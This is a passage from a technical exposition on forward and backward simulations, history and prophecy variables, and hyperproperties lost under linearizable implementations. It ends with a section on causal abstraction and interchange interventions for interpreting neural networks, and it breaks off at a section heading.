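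In other cases only a forward simulation works. Let A have a single state s, with a step a from s back to itself. Let B have two states, *first* and *second*. B starts in *first*, and a takes it to *second* from either state. The relation that pairs s with both states of B is therefore a forward simulation. BS2 allows a backward simulation to relate s only to *first*. BS3 would then require a step of B that ends in *first*, and B has none. A refinement fails for the same reason.

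### Why the relations prove implementation

Given a run of A and a forward simulation from A to B, we can build a run of B with the same trace from the beginning. FS1 supplies the start state and FS2 supplies each later state. This works even if the run of A is infinite, because we never have to change a state we have already chosen.

With a backward simulation, we start from the last state of a finite run of A. By BS1, this state is related to some state of B. We then use BS3 to work back one step at a time until we reach a state of B that is related to the start state of A's run. By BS2, that state of B is a start state. Every finite trace of A is therefore a trace of B.

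As with prophecy variables, infinite runs also require each state of A to be related to only finitely many states of B, a property Lynch and Vaandrager call image-finiteness. König's lemma then gives an infinite run of B from the finite ones.

Without this condition, the problem with the unlimited counter recurs. Let A again perform a forever, and let B start at any natural number and subtract 1 with each a. Relating A's state to every natural number gives a backward simulation, because every number is a start state of B and B can reach v from v + 1, even though B cannot perform a forever.

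### When a simpler proof is enough

The full method isn't needed when B is deterministic, meaning that it has one start state and any finite sequence of visible actions leads from a given state to at most one state. If every finite trace of A is a trace of such a B, there is a forward simulation from A to B. It relates s to u if some finite trace can take A to s and B to u. FS2 holds because u is the only state B can be in after that trace. Similarly, recording the past was enough when the higher-level specification could be in only one state after each visible history.

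Suppose also that A is a forest, which means that exactly one run leads to each state. Then only one trace leads to s, and B can be in only one state after that trace. The relation we just defined is therefore a function, so it is a refinement.

If A is a forest, every forward simulation from A to B contains a refinement, even if it relates one state of A to many states of B. To construct the refinement, we choose one related start state of B for each start state of A, then follow the branches of A, using FS2 to choose an image for each new state. The choices never conflict because no two branches meet. Lynch and Vaandrager suggest looking for a refinement in practice, since refinements are usually easier to check.

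If B is deterministic and every state of A is reachable, a backward simulation from A to B is already a refinement, so it has no advantage over one. Suppose it relates a state s of A to both u₁ and u₂. Some run of A with trace β leads to s. Following this run backwards from u₁ and from u₂ leads to a start state of B each time, so B can reach both states from a start state by β. Since B is deterministic, it has only one start state and β leads from it to at most one state, so u₁ = u₂.

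Unreachable states matter here. Suppose A and B each have a start state with no steps. A also has an unreachable state that repeats the action a forever, and B has an unreachable copy of the countdown. B is deterministic, but a backward simulation from A to B has to relate A's extra state to infinitely many of the countdown's numbers.

The last result of this kind holds whether or not B is deterministic. If A is a forest and every finite trace of A is a trace of B, there is a backward simulation from A to B. It relates each state s of A to every state B can be in when it has just completed β, the trace that leads to s, and has taken no further internal steps. BS1 holds because B has the trace β. BS2 holds because B has completed the empty trace before it takes any step. BS3 holds because any run of B that has just completed βa completed β earlier, and its state at that moment is related to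 s. If B has finite invisible nondeterminism, the relation is image-finite. In the example with b and c, this construction gives the table above.

### Relations and variables

Suppose C is A with a history variable h added. The function that erases h is a refinement from C to A, as before. Its inverse is a forward simulation from A to C, by H2 and H4.

Lynch and Vaandrager define history and prophecy relations in terms of simulations. A history relation from A to C is a forward simulation from A to C whose inverse is a refinement from C to A. A prophecy relation is defined the same way, but with a backward simulation. If either relation exists from A to C, then C is, up to a renaming of states, A with a history or prophecy variable added, even though the definitions do not mention variables. An image-finite prophecy relation corresponds to a prophecy variable with finitely many possible values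 at each state of A.

The main correspondences are as follows.

- There is a forward simulation from A to B exactly when some C has a history relation from A to C and a refinement from C to B.
- There is a backward simulation from A to B exactly when some C has a prophecy relation from A to C and a refinement from C to B. If either the simulation or the prophecy relation is image-finite, we can make the other image-finite too.

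One direction has a short proof. A history relation is a forward simulation by definition, and every refinement is also a forward simulation. Composing two forward simulations gives another, so A has a forward simulation to B. The same argument works for prophecy relations and backward simulations.

For the other direction, we build C from the simulation. Its states are the related pairs (s, u), and a pair is a start state if s and u both are. C can go from (s, u) to (t, v) by a if A can get from s to t by a and B can get from u to v by a. The function that keeps only u is a refinement from C to B. The function that keeps only s is a refinement from C to A, and its inverse is a backward simulation because, if A steps from s to t and the pair after the step is (t, v), by BS3 there is a u for the pair before it. With a forward simulation, we start from the pair before the step, and by FS2 there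 is a v for the pair after it.

For the automata with b and c, the construction gives this C.

| State of C | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| (0, 0′) | a to (1, p), or a to (1, q) |
| (1, p) | b to (2, 2′) |
| (1, q) | c to (3, 3′) |

The second component is a prophecy variable for A. When A reaches state 1, the value p predicts b and q predicts c. For the automaton that does a forever, C has the states (s, *first*) and (s, *second*), whose second component is a history variable that records whether a has happened yet.

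### Completeness

In Lynch and Vaandrager's version of the completeness theorem, if every finite trace of A is a trace of B, then there are automata C and D with a history relation from A to C, a prophecy relation from C to D, and a refinement from D to B. If B also has finite invisible nondeterminism, the prophecy relation can be image-finite.

For the proof, let C be A with a history variable that records the whole run, as in Abadi and Lamport's construction. Each state of C contains the only run that leads to it, so C is a forest, and there is therefore a backward simulation from C to B. This simulation splits into a prophecy relation from C to some D and a refinement from D to B, by the correspondence for backward simulations.

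A state of D consists of a finite run of A and one state that B could be in after the same trace. Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variable stored a whole run of the higher-level specification, and their mapping returned the last state of that run, which is the only part D needs.

If B lacks finite invisible nondeterminism, the theorem still provides C and D, but the prophecy relation may relate one state to infinitely many. The chain then guarantees only that the finite traces of A are traces of B, which the theorem already assumes. With finite invisible nondeterminism, the chain also guarantees this for infinite traces.

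We can also get from A to B without adding history or prophecy variables, by using a forward simulation and then a backward one. Let C be the automaton whose states are the finite traces of A. C is deterministic, so there is a forward simulation from A to C. C is also a forest, so there is a backward simulation from C to B.

### Recording first or guessing first

A forward-backward simulation combines these two steps in one relation between states of A and non-empty sets of states of B. Each start state of A must be related to a set of start states of B. If A has the step s –a→ t and s is related to the set S, then t must be related to some set T such that B can reach each member of T by a from some member of S. In the example with b and c, we can relate 1 to the set {p, q}. Klarlund and Schneider introduced these relations in 1989. Lynch and Vaandrager added the backward-forward simulation,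 which combines a backward simulation with a forward one that follows it.

For finite traces, a combined simulation exists in one order, forward then backward or the reverse, whenever it exists in the other, but the order matters if the number of guesses must be finite. In Lynch and Vaandrager's example, A does the action 0 any number of times and may then do one positive integer, after which it stops. B has the same traces, but when it does its kth 0, it must either fix k as the final integer or rule k out for good.

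If we first add a history variable that counts the zeros, a finite prophecy variable is enough. After k zeros, B has either fixed one of the integers 1 to k or not yet fixed any, so it can be in only k + 1 states.

Suppose we add the prophecy variable first, with finitely many guesses at the state where A is doing zeros. A can do any positive integer next, and each integer needs a guess that permits it, so some guess g permits infinitely many integers. Let n be one of them. Every guess at this state must be reachable by a 0 from some guess at the same state, so we can work back from g through n zeros to a start state. A forward simulation to B would therefore have to relate g to a state that B can be in after n zeros and that permits every integer g permits. If B has fixed an integer by then, its state permits only that integer. If B has not, its state does not permit n. No suitable state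 exists, so the history variable has to come first.

### Why the past and the future differ

Unlike a forward simulation, a backward simulation must relate every state of A to at least one state, and it must be image-finite if it is to cover infinite traces. Lynch and Vaandrager give much the same reason for this difference as Abadi and Lamport give for P6, which is that every run leading to a given state is finite, while a run leading away from it may be infinite.

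BS1 is necessary because the construction of B's run starts from a state related to the last state of A's run. The empty relation satisfies BS2 and BS3, so without BS1 we could wrongly conclude that any automaton implements any other. FS1 already prevents a forward simulation from being empty.

In classical automata theory, forward and backward simulations are completely symmetric. The automata have both start and final states, and a trace comes from a finite run from a start state to a final state. Reversing every step and swapping the start and final states turns forward simulations into backward ones.

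Forward and backward proofs also differ in how they use invariants. In a forward proof, we may assume that s and u satisfy the invariants of their automata. We don't have to prove that the next states do too, because a step from a reachable state leads to a reachable state. In a backward proof, we may assume that v satisfies B's invariant, but we must show that the earlier state u does too, because a reachable state can have unreachable predecessors, which might violate the invariant.

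In 1995, Lynch and Vaandrager could cite many proofs that used refinements, history variables and forward simulations, but only a few that used backward simulations or prophecy variables. A backward simulation also guarantees less than a history relation, since it can exist between two systems that make their choices at different times.

### Earlier and parallel proofs

Researchers had already proved a similar theorem for data types. *Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) treated a data type as a hidden set of values with three kinds of operation. An initialisation takes information from the user's program into the hidden values, other operations change those values, and a finalisation returns a result. A concrete data type C refines an abstract one A if every result a program can get from C is one it could also have got from A.

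Their two proof methods are relations that they call downward and upward simulations. A semicolon means that one relation follows another, and Aᵢ and Cᵢ are the abstract and concrete versions of the same operation. A downward simulation R, from abstract values to concrete ones, must satisfy

R ; Cᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ ; R.

If an abstract value is related to a concrete one, and the concrete operation changes the latter, then the abstract operation can produce a value related to the result. This is FS2. An upward simulation S, from concrete values to abstract ones, must satisfy

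Cᵢ ; S ⊆ S ; Aᵢ,

which is BS3. There are also conditions on initialisation and finalisation, and an upward simulation must relate each value to only finitely many others.

He Jifeng and colleagues proved that either kind of simulation is enough to establish refinement, and that the two together can establish every refinement. Their proof replaces the abstract type with a deterministic one that gives the same results. An upward simulation connects it to the original abstract type, and a downward simulation connects it to the concrete type. Designers can also use the inequalities to find the most permissive correct concrete operation, given the abstract operation and the intended relation. *Prespecification in data refinement*, by Hoare, He and Sanders, gives a method for calculating this operation with each kind of simulation.

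Abadi and Lamport proved their theorem two years after *Data Refinement Refined*. As Hesselink points out, neither proof refers to the other, and the two bibliographies share no items. Lynch and Vaandrager were surprised by how closely data refinement and trace inclusion agree. Data refinement concerns all the programs that might use a data type, whereas trace inclusion concerns sequences of actions. Yet the same totality and finiteness requirements appear in both once programs may contain loops or recursion.

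Several other people worked on versions of the theorem around 1990. Sistla proved that history relations and backward simulations together are complete, which is the middle step of the proof above. Klarlund and Schneider used a weaker definition of adding history, which required only a forward simulation from the old automaton to the new one. Under this definition, the new automaton keeps every trace of the old one but may gain others, so adding such a variable can change the visible behaviour.

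Jonsson found a more powerful kind of backward simulation, which may relate some states to infinitely many others, as long as every infinite run of A passes infinitely often through states that are related to only finitely many. Lynch and Vaandrager chose not to use it because checking this condition means reasoning about whole runs, which simulations are meant to avoid. Hesselink's definition of backward simulation includes a version of the condition.

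### What changes in other settings

Lynch and Vaandrager warn that results about simulations do not automatically carry over from one kind of system to another. For example, although internal actions correspond to stuttering, translating Lynch and Vaandrager's history variables into Abadi and Lamport's setting gives a slightly different definition from Abadi and Lamport's own.

Simulations are harder to compose when specifications have a supplementary condition. Hesselink requires both forward and backward simulations between such specifications to be flat, meaning that any higher-level run that matches a behaviour of the lower-level specification state by state must satisfy the higher-level supplementary condition. Composing two flat simulations can produce a relation that is not flat. The composition still proves that one specification implements the other, but it no longer counts as a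 forward simulation.

Trace inclusion alone does not establish liveness. A database that never answers a query can still satisfy trace inclusion, because its specification's automaton may also stop. Attie's *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* adds liveness requirements, each given as a pair of sets of states, Red and Green. A run that visits Red infinitely often must also visit Green infinitely often. For the database, Red might contain the states in which a particular query is waiting, and Green those in which the database has answered it. Attie extends refinements, forward simulations, image-finite backward simulations, and history and image-finite prophecy relations so that they carry these requirements from one level to another. The proofs still require reasoning only about finite stretches of runs.

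Completeness can fail if an observer can see that a system has refused an operation. Boiten and Derrick (2010), in *Incompleteness of Relational Simulations in the Blocking Paradigm*, studied data types whose operations are impossible in some states. The usual treatment adds an error state, to which every impossible operation leads, and then applies the theorem of He and colleagues to the enlarged data types. The proof of that theorem needs an intermediate data type that postpones every choice until the finalisation, so finalising one of its states may yield either success or an error. Adding an error state to a data type never produces such a state, because finalising an ordinary state yields success and only the error state yields an error.

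Boiten and Derrick give two data types, each with a single operation, such that one refines the other but no sequence of simulations between permitted data types can prove it. Bolton, Davies and Woodcock had earlier stated that the simulations were complete in this setting, but they did not check in their proof that the intermediate data type was permitted.

### Probabilistic systems

Hasuo's *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations* extends the definitions to probabilistic automata, in which each state has a probability of taking each possible step and a probability of terminating. The trace of a run is the finite word of actions it performs before terminating. A implements B if no word is more probable in A than in B. If both automata are certain to terminate, each automaton's word probabilities add up to 1, so A implements B only if both give every word the same probability.

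In place of a relation, a backward simulation is a function f that gives each state s of A a set of weights f(s)(u) on the states u of B, which add up to at most 1. Write A(s, a, t) for the probability that A goes from s to t by a, and B(u, a, v) for the corresponding probability in B. The counterpart of BS3 is that, for every s, a and v,

Σₜ A(s, a, t) · f(t)(v) ≤ Σᵤ f(s)(u) · B(u, a, v).

On the left, A takes a step and we then choose a state of B. On the right, we choose a state of B first and B then takes the step. Similar inequalities apply to start states and termination.

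To adapt the example with b and c, suppose that A does a and then does b or c with probability 1/2 each, while B goes from 0′ to p or q with probability 1/2 each. Both automata terminate after the second action. At state 1, f replaces the two guesses with a probability distribution that gives p and q weight 1/2 each. For every other state of A, f gives weight 1 to its partner in the table. Both sides of the inequality are then 1/2 for the step from 0 by a to p and for the step from 1 by b to 2′.

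If B went to p with probability 1/3 instead, no forward or backward simulation from A to B could exist. Hasuo proves that either kind guarantees that every word is at least as probable in B as in A, but the word ab would have probability 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B.

The completeness result uses a backward simulation followed by a forward one. The intermediate automaton draws a whole word at the start, with the probability A gives it, and then performs the word one action at a time. In the example, it draws ab or ac with probability 1/2 each. This automaton resembles the specification that chooses ten digits in advance, except that it chooses at random.

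Drawing a complete word is possible because the theory covers only runs that terminate. In one of Hasuo's examples, the probabilities of the words that a state can produce add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 belongs to a run that repeats *a* forever. The theory assigns no trace to that run. It also doesn't cover internal actions or automata that combine random and nondeterministic choices.

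## What can a proof that uses prophecy fail to preserve?

Refinement mappings, auxiliary variables and simulations are all used to prove that every visible run of the lower-level system is also a run of the higher-level one. This is enough for any requirement that we can check one run at a time, but it may not be enough when someone reacts to the system while it runs. In that case, replacing a component with a correct implementation can change the probability of an outcome.

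### A read that overlaps a coin flip

*Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) gives an example with a register R that holds one number, initially 1. One process, the writer, writes 2 to R, flips a fair coin to set c to 0 or 2, then writes c to R. Another process, the reader, reads R once. An attacker decides which process takes the next step and wants the reader to get a small number.

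Suppose first that R is atomic, meaning that each read or write happens in a single step. A read before both writes returns 1, and a read after both returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the average is 1 either way. The attacker can't bring the average below 1 even by waiting to see the coin, because R already holds 2 by then and the read can return less only if c is 0.

Now suppose that R is linearizable but not atomic. It consists of three bits, A[0], A[1] and A[2], which start as 0, 1, 0. To write v, a process sets A[v] to 1 and then sets the lower bits to 0. To read, a process reads the bits upward from A[0] until it finds a 1, then rereads the lower bits on the way back down, and returns the last position where it found a 1.

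The attacker lets the reader go up as far as A[1], where it finds a 1. The writer then takes all its steps, and finally the reader goes back down and checks A[0].

| c | Bits when the writer has finished | Result of the read | Place of the read in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | after both writes |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | before both writes |

The average is now 1/2. Either run could have happened with an atomic register, so the implementation is correct. But to get both results from an atomic register, the attacker would have to decide whether to run the read before the first write, when the writer has not yet flipped the coin. The attacker here doesn't need to see the coin, since the order of the steps is the same in both cases.

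Golab and colleagues find the same problem in the full version of the snapshot algorithm by Afek and colleagues. In that algorithm, a reader that detects two writes by the same process may return a snapshot stored by that process. An attacker can delay one write until after a coin flip, and then choose between a stored snapshot whose values sum to 2 and a fresh one whose values sum to −6. The expected sum is −2, whereas no attacker can get it below −1 with atomic snapshots.

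### Properties of a set of runs

An outcome's probability depends on many runs together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a property of a set of runs. For example, we can check whether the average response time within a run is below some limit by looking at that run alone, but to check the average over all runs we need the whole set.

Secrecy is also a hyperproperty, and proving inclusion is not enough to show that an implementation preserves it. Suppose a specification has a secret bit and a displayed bit, and allows all four combinations. Someone who sees the displayed bit learns nothing about the secret. An implementation that always displays the secret allows only two of the combinations. The specification permits both, so the implementation satisfies it but reveals the secret. This is possible because hyperproperties are not always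 closed under subsets (Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project*).

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) describes a less obvious leak. Three threads share a stack. Thread 1 pushes 0 and then pops an item into a public variable, *low1*. Thread 2 pushes 1 and then pops an item into *low2*. Once both have finished pushing, thread 3 pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit.

If the stack is atomic, no attacker can make *low1* always equal the secret. A pop that happens before thread 3 reads the secret can't depend on it. Later pops can return only 2 and the item directly beneath it, so none can return 0 for one value of the secret and 1 for the other.

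The attack works on a linearizable stack that stores its items in an array. A pop on this stack finds the current top and then, in separate steps, searches downwards for an item. The attacker runs the pushes of 0 and 1 in that order, lets both pops find the top, and pauses them. Thread 3 then pushes 2 and reads the secret. Both pops will start searching at the 1, so whichever continues first gets 1 and the other gets 0. The attacker lets thread 1 continue first if the secret is 1, and thread 2 otherwise, so *low1* always equals the secret.

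### What forward simulation preserves

Attiya and Enea represent the attacker's strategy by a scheduler, a rule that chooses the next step based on everything that has happened so far. The scheduler makes every choice inside the shared object, such as a register or stack, but does not determine the program's coin flips or secret inputs. Each scheduler therefore gives a set of runs covering the possible coin flips and inputs.

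An object O₁ strongly refines O₂ if, for every scheduler for a program that uses O₁, some scheduler for the same program with O₂ produces exactly the same set of runs, as far as the program can observe. Ordinary implementation only requires each run with O₁ to be possible with O₂ under some scheduler, which may differ from run to run.

Strong refinement preserves every hyperproperty. Suppose a program with O₂ has some hyperproperty under every scheduler. Any scheduler for the program with O₁ gives the same set of runs as some scheduler for the program with O₂, so this set has the hyperproperty. The argument also covers probabilities, provided that all the randomness is in the program and not in the object.

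Attiya and Enea proved that, for finite runs, O₁ strongly refines O₂ exactly when there is a forward simulation from O₁ to O₂. Given a forward simulation, we can build the scheduler for O₂ as the run proceeds. Whenever O₁ takes a step, FS2 gives matching steps of O₂ that don't depend on any coin the program has yet to flip.

The proof of the converse uses a program that outputs, before each step of O₁, which calls and returns will still be possible after that step. If O₁ strongly refines O₂, some scheduler for O₂ produces the same outputs. This scheduler leaves O₂ no choices, so the outputs determine the state of O₂. The earlier argument that there is always a forward simulation to a deterministic automaton therefore works here too.

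If there is no forward simulation, some program and scheduler produce a set of runs X with O₁ that no scheduler can produce for the same program with O₂. The program therefore always satisfies the hyperproperty "the set of runs is not X" with O₂, but can violate it with O₁.

### Strong linearizability

Golab and colleagues had already found the right condition for atomic specifications. To show that an object is linearizable, we arrange the operations of each run in an order that an atomic object could have followed. The object is strongly linearizable if we can choose these orders so that extending a run can only add operations to the end of its order.

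The three-bit register fails this test just before the coin flip, when the writer has written 2 and the reader has reached A[1]. The order must already contain the write of 2, because that write has finished. If the order places the read before this write, the read must return 1, which is wrong when c turns out to be 0. Otherwise, we can only add the read after the write, which is wrong when c turns out to be 2.

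Golab and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees each coin flip immediately gains nothing when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones. They also proved that, in general, no weaker condition ensures this. Attiya and Enea showed that an object is strongly linearizable exactly when it has a forward simulation to the atomic object.

Golab and colleagues proved that strong linearizability has no counterpart for a weaker attacker, one that cannot act between a process's coin flip and its next operation on a shared object. They considered counters that several processes can increase and decrease. For some randomized programs, replacing atomic counters with any natural implementation built from a certain set of basic operations gives the weaker attacker extra power.

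### Corrections for infinite runs

Attiya and Enea's proof covers only finite runs. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with infinite runs. Two threads each add a number to a shared variable and receive its old value. In the implementation, a thread loads the value and then tries to store the new one, but the attempt fails if the other thread has loaded the value in between. A scheduler can alternate the two threads so that both fail forever, whereas with an atomic object both always finish.

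A forward simulation still exists, because it can match each failed attempt with no step. Derrick and colleagues therefore require that some quantity that cannot decrease forever decreases whenever the simulation matches a step with no step. They proved that a forward simulation with this condition guarantees strong refinement for infinite runs too.

The condition turned out to be stricter than necessary. In *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022) drop it where the higher-level object could also take internal steps forever. The simulation then exists exactly when strong refinement holds. If the implementation can never take infinitely many internal steps in a row, an ordinary forward simulation is enough. They add that the equivalence with strong linearizability needs to be re-examined when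 infinite runs are included.

These corrections make the requirement stronger, so a system with no forward simulation still loses some hyperproperty.

### A guess made before the coin lands

The automata with *b* and *c* show how a prophecy variable fails. A does *a* and then either *b* or *c*, while B chooses between *b* and *c* when it does *a*. Suppose a user flips a fair coin just after *a*, and the attacker wants *b* to follow heads and *c* to follow tails.

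| System | When the choice between b and c occurs | Best chance of matching the coin |
|---|---|---|
| A | after the coin flip | 1 |
| A with a prophecy variable | before the coin flip | 1/2 |
| B | before the coin flip | 1/2 |

The prophecy variable takes the value p or q when *a* happens, and after that only the predicted action is possible. Each run of A has a correct guess, p for heads followed by *b* and q for tails followed by *c*. This is enough to prove that adding the variable loses no run. But the two runs need different guesses before the coin lands, and until then they are identical. A scheduler for the extended system therefore has to choose p or q while the attacker can still make that guess wrong.

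Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager (2007) proved in *Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts* that differences in when an automaton makes its choices become observable if it runs alongside others that flip coins and schedulers control the whole system.

We lose the hyperproperty when we add the prophecy variable. Erasing the guess gives a forward simulation from the extended system to A, but a prophecy relation gives only a backward simulation from A to the extended system, so Lynch and Vaandrager prove only that A and the extended system have the same traces. The refinement mapping from the extended system to B does not cause the loss, since every refinement mapping is also a forward simulation.

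A history relation provides forward simulations in both directions. Lynch and Vaandrager point out that it is a kind of bisimulation, a relation under which each system can match every step of the other from any pair of related states. They conclude that history relations preserve behaviour "in a very strong sense". A record of the past contains only what has already happened, so a scheduler for the extended system can fill it in without needing the result of the coin toss in advance. A history variable that satisfies H4 also preserves infinite runs, because H4 matches each step of the original system with an actual step of the extended system.

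A proof that uses prophecy doesn't show that any hyperproperty is lost, because a forward simulation may also exist. Lamport and Merz used a prophecy variable for the averaging system that could undo its inputs, although a stuttering variable would have been enough. A forward simulation therefore exists for that system, and programs keep their hyperproperties for finite runs whichever proof we choose.

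### Specifications that postpone the choice

If an implementation has no forward simulation to the atomic specification, we can look for a weaker specification that leaves the same choices open. For the simplified snapshot algorithm, Attiya and Enea use one in which a reader takes any number of instantaneous snapshots and may return any of them. The algorithm has a forward simulation to this specification, so a programmer can analyse the probabilities of a program's outcomes with the simpler object in place of the algorithm. The simpler object still explicitly allows the attacker to choose the result late.

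Lamport and Merz use a very similar intermediate specification for the same algorithm. The first part of their proof reaches that specification with a history variable and preserves hyperproperties of finite runs, but the second part uses prophecy and may not preserve them. Herlihy and Wing's queue likewise has a forward simulation to a specification that keeps its items only partly in order.

In *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a specification of this kind for any data type whose operations are always possible and have only one permitted result in each state. Their universal object stores the calls and returns so far and one possible order of the operations. Whenever an operation takes effect, the object may replace the whole order with another, as long as the results already fixed stay the same. An implementation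 is linearizable exactly when it has a forward simulation to this object. Wang and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that Herlihy and Wing's queue has such a simulation, whereas some earlier proofs of that queue relied on backward simulation or prophecy variables.

This guarantees only the hyperproperties that programs have with the universal object, which can keep revising its order after a coin has landed. It does not restore the hyperproperties that programs have with an atomic queue.

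Linearizable implementations of the same data type can also differ in this respect. Wang and colleagues find a forward simulation from Herlihy and Wing's queue to another design, the time-stamped queue, but none in the opposite direction. By Attiya and Enea's theorem, replacing a time-stamped queue with Herlihy and Wing's preserves every hyperproperty of finite runs, but the reverse replacement can give an attacker new power over some programs.

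## What plays the part of a refinement mapping in a neural network?

A refinement mapping shows that a system running without intervention does only what its specification allows. Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a neural network usually also want to know how the network responds to interventions. If the network uses the algorithm, changing the activations that represent one of the algorithm's variables should affect the output just as changing the variable would. Causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. In place of a refinement mapping, it uses an abstraction map, which is a function from states of the network to states of the algorithm.

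### The equality task

A common test case is a task with four inputs, x₁ to x₄. The answer is yes if (x₁ = x₂) equals (x₃ = x₄), that is, if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes B₁, whether x₁ = x₂, and B₂, whether x₃ = x₄. Its answer C is yes if B₁ = B₂.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network for this task with weights chosen by hand. We let each input be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four activations:

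h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. On any input, p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer contains max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output is

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

If p = q, then y = 0, which means yes. Otherwise y = 0.01, which means no. (The printed weights lack the minus sign before 0.99. Without it, the network would answer no when neither pair matches.)

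Both the network and the algorithm are causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and output. An intervention replaces the rules for some variables with fixed values, and the variables that depend on them are then recomputed with their usual rules.

The abstraction map τ for this example leaves the inputs unchanged. It sets B₁ to yes if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to yes if h₃ = h₄, and C to yes if y = 0. It ignores the second hidden layer.

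### Two routes to the same state

Suppose we intervene on the network and run it. We can apply τ to the resulting state to get a state of the algorithm. Alternatively, we can translate the intervention into one on the algorithm and run the algorithm. Causal abstraction requires both routes to end at the same place:

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i),

where i is any permitted intervention on the network and ω(i) is its translation. Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must agree on ordinary runs too.

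The choice of ω affects which models count as abstractions of each other. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) consider two models with the variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and in the second, the two variables are independent. Suppose that the only permitted intervention on the first model sets X₁, and the only one on the second sets both variables to the same value. If ω may map these interventions to each other, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though their causal structures differ.

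Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. If τ maps the set of all network states containing the values fixed by i onto exactly the set of algorithm states containing certain fixed values, then ω(i) is the intervention that fixes those algorithm values. In our example, setting (h₁, h₂) to (1, 0) translates to setting B₁ to no. We consider only interventions that set both activations, because h₁ alone does not determine B₁. The same problem arises in Beckers and Halpern's election example, where the higher-level model records only the total vote of each of three groups. Making a particular voter vote in favour does not correspond to any obvious intervention on the totals.

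### One intervention with actual values

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input and save some of its activations. We then run it on a base input, but replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones before computing the later layers. We replace the matching variable in the algorithm in the same way.

Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 1, 1). We replace the base's values of h₁ and h₂, which together represent B₁, with the source's.

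| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
| C in the algorithm | no | no | yes |

The network and the algorithm both answer no on each of the two inputs and yes after the swap, so the swap cannot have just copied the source's answer, which was no.

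The only values inputs can give (h₁, h₂) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The map sets B₁ to yes for (0, 0) and no for the other two, so B₁ is yes exactly when p = 0. Likewise, B₂ is yes exactly when q = 0. Since y = 0 exactly when p = q, the network and the algorithm agree after any swap of either variable or both.

The agreement would fail if we allowed arbitrary values of h₁ and h₂. If we set (h₁, h₂) to (1, 1) when x₃ = x₄, the map gives B₁ = yes and B₂ = yes, so the algorithm answers yes. But p is now 2 and q is 0, so y = 0.02 and the network answers no. No input can produce (1, 1), because every input makes at least one of h₁ and h₂ equal 0. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the map undefined on such values, whereas Beckers and Halpern require it to cover every value. Leaving these values out resembles using an invariant to exclude unreachable states in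 a refinement proof, but it excludes values of one part of the network rather than whole states.

*Causal Abstraction* also gives a larger handmade network in which each input is one of three shapes. There are 81 possible combinations of inputs, 6,561 ways to pair a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, where each source corresponds to one intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree on every permitted intervention.

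### Alignment maps

So far each of the algorithm's variables has had its own neurons. Beckers and Halpern call this constructive abstraction. The map divides the network's variables into separate groups, computes each of the algorithm's variables from its own group, and ignores the rest. A trained network may instead spread the information about one of the algorithm's variables over many neurons, each of which also carries information about other variables.

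Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers true if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂, and we might try to match V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

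With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping V₁ gives the algorithm two true values, so it outputs true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the output is false. The attempt fails because h₁ depends on both inputs.

If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before the swap, we recover the pair (x₁, x₂), which is (0, 1) on the base. Replacing the first number with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the total is 0.08 and the network outputs true.

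The rotation here is an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for an invertible function applied to a layer's activations to expose the parts that match an algorithm's variables. The function must be invertible so that we can return to ordinary activations after changing one of these parts. Each layer has its own alignment map. If the map leaves every activation unchanged, we are back to matching variables with separate neurons.

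### Distributed alignment search

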